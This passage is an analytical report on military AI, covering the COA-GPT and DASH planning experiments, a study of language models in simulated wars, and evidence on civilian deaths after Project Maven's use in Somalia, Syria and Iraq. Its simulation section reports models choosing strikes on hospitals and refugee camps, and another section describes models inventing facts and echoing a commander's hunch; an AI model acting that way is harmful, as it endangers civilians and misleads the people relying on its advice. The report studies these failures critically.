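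Time therefore affects p as well as c. A plan that was right when the staff began it may be wrong by the time the commander approves it, and a faster process leaves less time for it to go out of date. The comparison at the start of this section counted only wrong strikes, but a full account would also include the threats each staff missed. Suppose the slow staff fails to stop six launchers a day and the fast one only two, and that each surviving launcher kills three people. Speed then saves 12 lives a day. If the nine additional wrong strikes kill one civilian each, the fast staff causes fewer deaths overall, but if they kill two each, it causes more. Even if the total favours the fast staff, the law does not allow an attacker to skip feasible precautions on the ground that speed saves lives elsewhere.

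Some supporters argue that speed also shortens wars. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told the Post that the faster Israel finds and removes enemy capabilities, the shorter the war will be and the fewer casualties there will be. But if a faster campaign kills twice as many civilians a day as a slower one, it reduces total civilian deaths only if it ends in less than half the time. The war in Gaza had lasted more than 14 months when the Post published its findings, which counts against the simplest form of the argument. However, wars last for many reasons other than the pace of targeting, and nobody knows how long a slower campaign would have taken.

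The IDF told the Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made targeting more accurate, but gave the paper no figures to support this. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF who thinks Western armed forces must adopt AI, called it a "game-changer" for pace but doubted that it was one for quality.

Speed is most justified against targets that move or are about to fire, because information about them soon goes out of date. It is much less justified against a fixed building, because the building will be in the same place tomorrow and staff can use another day to identify who is inside. A commander may still want to hit some fixed sites at once, such as air defences that must be destroyed before the enemy can use them. But a headquarters could reserve the fast process for those few sites and review the rest more slowly.

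## How sound machine-written plans are

Software that drafts whole courses of action needs different checks from software that proposes targets. A staff can check whether a plan's parts fit together, run the plan through a simulator, or play it against an opponent. A plan that passes one of these tests can still fail another.

### From an order to a plan

The US Army's research laboratory has published an early and unusually detailed example of machine planning. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, connected language models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family to a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. The mission was to get 16 units across a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. Drafting and testing a plan took five steps:

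1. The researchers told the model to act as a military commander's assistant and gave it short extracts from doctrine on attack and defence.
2. They described the mission and the map, including the coordinates of four bridges, and listed the position of every friendly and enemy unit. In some runs the model also received a satellite image with the forces marked on it.
3. The model wrote a name for the plan, a description of the strategy and one command for each friendly unit. It could tell a unit to move to a point and fight anything on the way, or to attack one particular enemy unit.
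4. A program drew the plan on a map. The person reviewing it could ask for changes in ordinary language, and the model rewrote the plan.
5. Once that person approved the plan, the game played it out and counted the losses.

The first draft took seconds and the final plan a few minutes. But the model had the location of every enemy unit, which no real staff has.

### What the simulator's score measures

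The game gave 10 points for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and for each enemy unit destroyed. It took away 10 for each friendly unit that was destroyed or retreated over a bridge. Each version of COA-GPT wrote five plans, and the researchers ran each plan ten times. The best version scored 3.4 percent less on average than a human expert who played the mission 15 times, and the expert's scores varied more. COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the expert did.

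The expert steered the units throughout the battle, while COA-GPT gave each unit a single command at the start. That makes its score more impressive and may explain some of its losses. But the expert never had to write a plan, so the result doesn't compare machine planning with human planning. The researchers also supplied some of the tactics. In two rounds of feedback, they had the model send both aviation units against the enemy's aircraft, then split most of the ground force to attack the enemy's artillery. Average scores rose with each round.

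The score is also a poor measure of mission success because, as Goecks and Waytowich describe it, it includes no points for seizing the objective. If all 16 friendly units cross the river once, they earn 160 points. A plan that then destroys all 17 enemy units and loses 12 of its own ends with 210 points, the same as a plan that destroys only five enemy units and loses none.

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, uses the Vietnam War to warn against relying on numbers such as force ratios and casualty estimates. US commanders measured progress by counting enemy dead, and units exaggerated the counts to please their superiors. He cites a later study in which only 2 percent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure. He accepts that force ratios and casualty estimates have some value, but says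 they leave out the enemy's reactions.

In COA-GPT's simulator, the enemy defended fixed positions at the river crossings, and its aircraft flew a set patrol route. A plan that beats such an enemy may fail against one that counterattacks or blows up a bridge. Goecks and Waytowich, who developed COA-GPT, want future simulators to model an enemy commander's intentions.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

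The US Air Force has compared software with human crews in a series of events called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. At each event, developers had about two weeks to build planning tools alongside the people who would use them. Seven teams took part in each of the second and third events, six from industry and one from the Air Force's battle lab in Las Vegas.

| | DASH 2, July 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
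|---|---|---|
| Task | Match weapons to targets | Draft courses of action for problems in the air, at sea, in space and in cyberspace |
| People alone | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans workable |
| Software | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Under a minute; 97% of the best tool's plans workable |

The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the official account of DASH 2, describes the software's accuracy as on par with people's. But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, told reporters that some of the machine's plans were not completely viable and that the errors were subtle, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He gave the example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*,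 of a plan that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Both descriptions could be true if the human crews also produced many flawed plans.

In one case, 70 percent of a tool's recommendations were valid, and a single change to its algorithm would have raised that to more than 90 percent. Software has an advantage over officers here because one correction improves every later plan, whereas each officer has to learn the same lesson individually.

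The number of options is less clearly an advantage. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, 90 of the 300 would be faulty, and an officer who spent a minute on each of the 300 would need five hours to check them. A staff would probably look only at the first few, so it would be more useful to know how often the top-ranked plan works.

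### What counted as a workable plan

The 97 and 48 percent figures come from *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account of DASH 3. They are the shares of plans considered "viable and tactically valid", a phrase Henley does not define. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the Air Force evaluated the plans, but not who judged them or whether the judges knew which plans came from software.

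Claude's remarks about DASH 2 suggest that judges looked for parts of a plan that didn't fit together, such as the wrong sensor for the weather. A plan can pass that check and still fail against a capable enemy. DASH 3 also did not fully simulate weather. The organisers introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97 percent figure therefore doesn't show that the tools had learned to allow for cloud.

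The human crews were at a disadvantage. Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, told Breaking Defense that the organisers deliberately gave them unfamiliar problems and an hour to solve them, under constant pressure. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing documents, about 20 pages in all, but the company with the best tool had reworked every spreadsheet and text so that its software could use them. A practised staff doing familiar work would probably score well above 48 percent. But people in wars also face unfamiliar problems with little time, and the tool's advantage could be real in those conditions.

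Reporting only the best tool makes software look better than it is. Suppose all seven teams had built tools whose plans were workable 90 percent of the time, and each tool wrote 30 plans. Any one tool would have about an 18 percent chance of producing at least 29 workable plans (97 percent), and the chance that at least one of the seven would do so is about 76 percent. Luck could account for a few points of the lead over people, but not for most of the 49-point gap. Henley does not give the number of plans, so the real margin of error is unknown.

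None of the tools was ready for operational use, Ohlund said, and drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the output "80% solutions" that gave people a good start. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force researcher, said in the Dayton Daily News article *Air Force advances AI tools, thanks in part to Wright-Patt AFRL* that people and software together would outperform either alone. She may be right, but the two percentages from DASH 3 compare machine plans with human ones and don't cover plans that people and software made together.

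### Planning programmes in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force held a larger experiment, MASH, which combined tools from the first three DASH events, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. Ohlund said the analysis was still under way but that early trends showed much faster decisions and more options for commanders (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). He gave no figure for how many of the options would have worked.

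Another DASH followed in July. According to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, competing companies' programs ran in one environment through government-owned software. This could make it easier to test several planning tools on the same problem and replace a bad one. The Air Force also designed the process so that successful tools could move to classified networks, where real planning takes place.

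*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a more ambitious Pentagon programme, as a prototype for planning across a whole theatre of war. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, awarded the work in March 2025 to a team that included Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. The software is meant to draft operations plans and orders, then wargame the courses of action automatically. It was to go first to the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, and later to all combatant commands.

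Automated wargaming could let a staff test many more plans than it could by hand, and interest in it is growing. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports a top Air Force official's statement on November 30, 2026 that AI would transform military wargames. But if the same model both writes the plan and plays the enemy, it may make the same mistake in both roles. A model that wrongly assumes tanks cannot cross a marsh will leave that side undefended and will not attack there when it plays the enemy.

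### Unlawful targets in simulated wars

Drinkall, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tested whether language models would choose unlawful targets. Each simulation had six fictional countries, all run by the same model, and began with a surprise attack by one on another. In each of 14 turns, a country could choose up to three actions, not counting messages, from a list of 30 that ranged from peace talks to air strikes. Five of the 30 were strikes on civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps, and another five were strikes on "dual-use" targets, which serve both civilians and armed forces, such as railway stations and power plants.

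Drinkall ran GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 through 30 simulations each.

| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | about 67% | about 33% | about 17% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

The first row makes civilian strikes look more common than they were. Six countries could each take three actions per turn for 14 turns, or 252 in all, and a single civilian strike by any of them counted as a breach. Choosing at random from the 29 non-message actions would have produced about 43 civilian strikes per simulation. Even Llama mostly avoided them. Still, a planning aid that occasionally proposes bombing a hospital is dangerous if a tired staff might approve the proposal.

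Civilian strikes became more common as the wars went on. At least one occurred in 2.5 percent of turns during the first four turns, compared with 25.3 percent during the last five, when Llama's rate was 47.3 percent. Drinkall also cites earlier research in which models that answered single questions well struggled to stay consistent over long exchanges. Testing a model on a single plan could therefore miss faults that appear later in an operation.

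Regional differences were small. Drinkall set the same war in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East and ran ten simulations per region for each model. Civilian strikes did not differ clearly by region, but Gemini chose 82 percent more dual-use strikes in the Middle East and 56 percent more in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea. Llama chose 48 percent more in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea. A command's choice of model seems to matter more than where it fights, although ten simulations are too few to rule out regional bias.

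Half the available actions were strikes, and Drinkall acknowledges that this may have encouraged aggression. The study also had no human players, so it can't show whether officers in the same simulation would have chosen fewer unlawful targets or escalated less. Its models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Wood and colleagues warn that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to another. A model playing the leader of a country at war has a different task from one that drafts a plan under a staff's rules.

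The simulation also labelled every target correctly, so it tested whether a model would attack a target labelled as a hospital. In Minab, the record described a school as a military building, so a model that never chose a civilian target in the simulation could still have recommended striking the school.

### Faults in machine plans and human ones

**Invented facts** are the best-known fault of language models. A model asked to plan a tank crossing over a bridge of unknown strength might write that the bridge can carry 70 tonnes. The DASH 3 team observed no invented facts. One likely reason is that the tools worked from a fixed set of documents that people had checked, a well-established precaution. A real staff often has no such set. Ohlund also remained wary of models that have not learned military jargon and acronyms.

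People also get facts wrong under pressure. In DASH 3 they often forgot or misremembered what they had read, while the best tools retained all of it. However, an officer who half-remembers a figure may say so, whereas a model can write an invented figure as confidently as a real one. Linking every figure in a plan to its source document would help a reviewer find both misremembered and invented figures.

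A model may also **agree with the commander's hunch** whether or not the facts support it. COA-GPT followed both of the researchers' instructions, and the plans improved because the instructions were sensible. Goecks and Waytowich did not report what happened when a person asked for something foolish. One test would be to give the model the same facts twice, adding once that the commander expects an attack from the north and once that he or she expects it from the south. If the model's estimate of the enemy's intentions changes with the commander's opinion, the estimate is of little use.

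Human staffs were telling commanders what they wanted to hear long before software did. Units in Vietnam inflated body counts to please their superiors, and a staff that develops only its commander's favourite plan gives the commander nothing to compare it with. Software could be better, because it has no career to protect and a staff can order it to argue against the commander. It could also make the problem worse if a commander can get a polished plan for any idea in seconds, without first persuading a sceptical operations officer.

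**Options that share one assumption** can look varied but all fail if that assumption is wrong. COA-GPT's instructions required each plan to differ significantly from the others, but ten plans with different routes to the same bridge would all fail if the bridge were down. Adding more options of the same kind gives no protection against this shared-cause error.

Groupthink, in which members of a group keep their doubts to themselves to preserve agreement, has the same effect on a human staff. But two headquarters that use the same model may have the same blind spots, whereas different groups of officers may have different ones. A staff could have the software list the assumptions behind each plan, then ask for at least one plan that would still work if the most important assumption proved false.

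The last fault is **fluent text that hides a gap**. One of COA-GPT's plans, "Operation Multiple Bridges", proposed to secure footholds across the river and then launch a concentrated attack on the objective. But neither of the two available commands could make a unit wait, and each unit kept its one command for the whole battle, so the orders could not separate the two phases. The model's instructions also required the description to explain why the plan was feasible, acceptable and suitable, so it would contain a favourable verdict whether or not anyone had tested the plan.

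People also make mistakes in plans that look neat. The sample plan that Goecks and Waytowich wrote into the model's instructions gives an aviation unit a command containing an infantry unit's number. Reviewers can ask a human planner about such a slip, and the planner may remember how it happened. A model can also answer, but its explanation may be fluent and no more reliable than its plan. Reviewers would do better to trace each unit through the orders, hour by hour, and check whether it has the time, fuel and route to do what the plan describes.

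### A trial against a thinking opponent

A better trial would have experienced officers play the enemy. They would see only what their own scouts and sensors could detect, and could change their plans as the battle developed. The organisers would randomly assign each mission to people working alone, people with planning software, or software alone, with its top-ranked plan carried out unchanged. Every group would have the same total time, so people with software could use any time they saved to check its plans.

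Umpires would not know who had written each plan. They would use rules fixed before the first game to record whether the mission succeeded, how many troops were lost and how many civilians were harmed. The scenarios should include false reports and missing data, since a perfect list of enemy units would favour the software.

The trial would have to be large. Suppose people alone succeed in half their missions, and the organisers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 65 percent with software. With the usual 5 percent limit on false alarms, the number of games needed in each group is

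**(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.35) / (0.65 − 0.5)² ≈ 166**

or about 500 games for all three groups. Large staff exercises are too expensive to repeat that often. A cheaper start would be to replace the scripted enemy in a game like COA-GPT's with a human player.

The same opponents should also face the software many times. If a tool favours attacks on the flank, the opponents may notice by the fifth game and prepare an ambush. A real enemy could learn the same habits by asking a similar commercial model what it would do. If people with software won more often than people alone in the first games but not in later ones, the tool's early success would have depended on surprise. If the people with software kept their lead without harming more civilians, that would be much stronger evidence for machine planning than a judge's opinion that a plan looked workable. Comparing their results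 with those of the group whose plans went ahead unchanged would show how much human review had contributed.

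## Whether civilian harm fell where AI was used

Exercises and simulations can show whether a staff plans better with software, but not whether fewer civilians die when armed forces use it in war. The most direct public evidence is a comparison of US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven came into use. Reporters have also looked into Maven's role in strikes in Syria and Iraq.

### Somalia before and after Maven

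In December 2017 Maven's image-recognition software reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia that housed US special forces. By then the US had run a covert campaign of raids and drone strikes there for over a decade, mainly against the insurgent group al-Shabaab. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation that Airwars published with The Intercept on November 18, 2026, compared the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The arrival date comes from Manson's book on Maven. The counts below are Airwars' own, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026). The last row divides deaths by strikes.

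| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came with the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. Maven's goals include finding more targets, so looking only at deaths per strike would leave out any deaths in strikes that the software made possible.

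Chance alone could explain the increase in harm per strike. The published fractions are consistent with 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and 32 of the 153 later ones harming civilians. With those counts, the gap is about 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed to the deaths, though the headline of the version in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), could lead readers to think that AI caused them. Because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases.

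### Looser rules in the same year

Shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration relaxed those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) also reports a lower threshold for drone strikes and a weaker standard of certainty about civilian casualties. The military also came to use private contractors more.

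Strikes were increasing before the software could have had much effect. Purkiss (2018), writing for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year in office, more than triple the previous year's number. Maven was in Somalia for only the last weeks of that year. The total combines both countries, so it does not show the increase in Somalia alone, but it suggests that policy was already increasing the number of strikes.

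A before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of everything that changed. Airwars' minimum count of deaths per strike rose by 32 percent. That could happen if the looser rules raised deaths by 65 percent and the software cut them by 20 percent (1.65 × 0.8 = 1.32), or if the rules raised them by 10 percent and the software raised them by another 20 percent (1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32). The counts fit both cases equally well, so they are not evidence that AI raised the toll, but they do weaken any argument that cites Somalia as proof that AI lowered it.

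Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a review of 884 air operations between 2007 and May 2025 that also linked the civilian toll to the rules for authorising strikes and to how much civilian harm commanders could accept. The review found that night attacks produced the largest share of casualties. A fair test of Maven would therefore have to compare strikes made under the same rules and at similar times of day.

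One strike from the later period shows that people could make mistakes even with good video. On April 1, 2018, near the town of El Buur, a US drone strike killed 22-year-old Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter Mariam, who had caught a ride in a pickup. A special operations task force had logged everyone who got in and out, but mistook the woman and child for one man. According to The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023), the Pentagon's inquiry found the task force had followed standard procedures. Nothing in that account suggests that AI played a part. A detector that counted two people instead of one might have prompted a second look, but correctly labeling each of them "person" would not have shown the crew that one was a child.

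The result also depends on how the years are divided. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* reports older Airwars figures by president, which show a fall in civilian deaths per operation. Under Bush and Obama, 67 operations killed at least 59 civilians, or 0.88 per operation. During Trump's first term, 276 strikes and ground operations killed at least 134, or 0.49 per operation. Garowe Online also reports that strikes harming civilians fell by 75 percent after the pandemic began in 2020. If Maven was still in use in Somalia then, anyone who blames it for the rise after 2017 would, by the same reasoning, have to credit it with the later fall.

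### What the first models could do

Even a clear result from Somalia would be a poor guide to today's software. According to Manson's book, the first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30 percent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent. Engineers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia, so the models may have done better there, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

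Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known US wars. Manson adds that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high". Their comments suggest that the military used Somalia partly to experiment, but do not show that anyone launched a strike because of a wrong detection. Software that misses most objects may also have influenced few decisions.

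According to GZERO Media, the Maven programme began with the narrow task of analysing drone footage. The Maven Smart System of 2026 does much more, so it could prevent errors that the 2017 models could not detect, such as a strike based on an outdated site record. It could also spread a wrong record to many more users.

### The van at Barisha

AI's role is better documented in a strike on October 26, 2019, during the US raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was focused on his compound. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Manson's book revealed the detection only in 2026. Shabibi reports that the vehicle, about 300 metres from the compound, was a van carrying three farm workers home from an olive press. The strike killed Khaled Mustafa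 Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat lost his right arm.

The US military concluded that it had harmed no civilians. Its assessment, dated June 9, 2020, found that the men posed a threat because they had not heeded warning fire, NPR (2023) reports. Troops had fired two volleys near the village at the start of the operation to keep civilians indoors, but Barakat said he and his friends saw no such warning. NPR established from aerial images and a redacted copy of the assessment that troops fired warning shots only seconds before the airstrikes. The Pentagon offered no evidence that the men were combatants beyond the troops' split-second judgement, and it acknowledged finding no weapons, according to NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020).

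The assessment had recommended compiling an intelligence dossier, but US officials did not compile one. Five years after the raid, Central Command told NPR that a second review was "nearing the end" and would make a final determination of the men's status. Shabibi reports that the Pentagon never released the results.

If these accounts are right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and people decided that the men inside were hostile. But because of the detection, the commander had to make a decision that would not otherwise have arisen, with almost no time to make it. In the formula for uncaught errors, Maven added to N without supplying the information needed to keep c high. The same detection might have saved American soldiers if the van had carried armed men, so its value depended on what anyone could learn about the van before firing.

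### The strikes of February 2024

On the night of February 2–3, 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a deadly drone attack on a US base in Jordan. Later that month, Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that the military had been using computer vision "to identify where there might be threats". Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) calls her remarks the US military's first such public declaration about individual strikes.

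One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The military has accepted that it killed him unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence. A military report in late 2024 found it "more likely than not" that two civilians had died in that night's strikes, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, a repost of an article from The Independent. A Pentagon review the following summer admitted one civilian casualty. Other reports put the death toll at up to three civilians and up to five medical workers from Iraq's Popular Mobilisation Forces.

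Whether AI helped select the car is in dispute. A Central Command spokesperson first told Airwars and The Independent that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point" in the targeting, but then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described. Both statements can be true if the investigation never examined the software. Airwars has read hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments and says none examined the technology used to choose the target.

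Jessica Dorsey, the Utrecht law professor, says in The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in a strike, and that commanders should be able to question the intelligence behind the strike. Even if Maven did find the car, the identification may have been correct. Al-Rawi was a bystander, so investigators would also need to know whether anyone checked for people nearby before the launch, and whether the software could have warned of them.

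### Harm that AI may have prevented

Barisha and the February 2024 strikes came to public attention because people died. To show that AI protects civilians, supporters need cases in which it led someone to notice a civilian and call off a strike. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the quoted reply includes no example of a strike that Maven stopped and no figure for lives saved.

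The claim is still plausible. Software that detects people human observers missed, as Maven reportedly did in Afghanistan, could reveal a family near a target. But the same ability led to the attack at Barisha. Detecting someone protects that person only if the staff responds by looking again.

Official reviews of civilian harm are not designed to show whether AI reduced it. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a report required by Congress in which the Pentagon accepted that two attacks in Yemen in 2025 had killed that many civilians. Such a report can establish who died, but an audit of AI would also need to establish which software the staff used, what it displayed, and what the staff would have done without it.

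Just after the Minab strike, Marcus, a well-known critic of current AI, wrote in *Is AI already killing people by accident?* that nobody will really know whether AI helps or hurts until the military studies collateral damage empirically.

### Why the balance is hard to measure

The number of US strikes that Maven has supported is classified. The military may not always know whether AI contributed to a strike, as the dispute over al-Rawi's death suggests, but it could keep better records. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over part of Maven, already puts a standard disclosure on AI-generated intelligence products. If that disclosure stayed with the information until the strike, investigators could at least sort strikes by whether AI had contributed.

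Prevented errors are harder to count than errors that cause harm. A strike on a school leaves bodies, witnesses and damage visible in satellite images. When an officer removes a school from the target list, the only trace may be a deleted entry, and nobody visits the site to confirm that the officer was right.

Casualty counts also differ widely. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, the mother and daughter near El Buur. Airwars' highest estimate was almost 140. The Intercept (2019) reported that Amnesty International found 14 civilian deaths in five strikes for which the Pentagon had admitted none.

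Part of the difference comes from standards of proof. Africa Command confirmed carrying out strikes near the Somali town of Jamaame in November 2025, but did not accept responsibility for 10 to 12 reported civilian deaths because the evidence fell short of its standard. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* adds that a UN-led network recorded 12 deaths in the area during a mix of ground fighting and airstrikes, which made it impossible to tell who caused each death.

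Even the number of strikes is uncertain. A UN analysis cited by Horn Diplomat found 74 airstrikes in Somalia between January 2016 and October 2017, of which only 14 were "US supported". Airwars attributed 64 to US forces over a slightly different two-year period. A count that always misses half the deaths can still show a trend, but not if the share it misses changes, for example because local monitors improve or al-Shabaab shuts down the phone network.

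The Pentagon also cut staff at its operational test office in 2025. The office independently checks whether new systems work under realistic conditions, so it would be well suited to study Maven. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warns in Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say* that rapid deployment of untested AI could cause excessive civilian harm. Having fewer testers makes such harm harder to rule out, but the cut is not evidence that it has occurred.

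### How to measure the net effect

The Somalia data include far too few strikes to reliably detect a change in the share that harmed civilians. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 14 to 10 percent, researchers would need about 1,030 strikes in each group, even if nothing else had changed. Airwars had 64 in one group and 153 in the other. The Iran campaign was large enough, but Manson says in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that every US combatant command now uses Maven, so there is no obvious group of similar strikes without it for comparison.

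Blind re-vetting of past targets would avoid this problem. Two teams of officers would vet the same files from the original records, one with the software and one without. Neither team would know whether a target had been struck or what investigators later found. The researchers would have to exclude famous cases. A language model may also have been trained on news reports about less famous strikes, so they would need to disguise names and places or use a model trained before the strike.

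In an invented example with 1,000 files, the team without software wrongly approves 20 targets. The team with software rejects 12 of those but wrongly approves four others, for a total of 12 errors. Comparing only the totals, 20 and 12, would hide the four new errors, which matter as much as the 12 that disappeared. The result would also be less conclusive than it looks, because chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 12 to four about 8 percent of the time.

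Old files contain only the targets that people proposed at the time, so this method would miss a case like the van at Barisha. Researchers could include such cases by running the software on archived video and having officers vet any additional targets it found. If the officers wrongly approved nine of these, the staff with software would make 21 errors in all, one more than the staff without it.

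Militaries could use new features to test the software's effect on civilian harm in real operations. Palantir's tools for rechecking old intelligence, for example, could go first to randomly chosen units and reach the rest a few months later. During those months, every unit would record which targets it cancelled, why, and whether a person or the software had flagged the problem. Independent investigators would then examine a sample of both the cancelled targets and the strikes that went ahead. If units with the tools cancelled more targets that turned out to be civilian, without approving more wrong targets, supporters would have direct evidence that the software had prevented harm.
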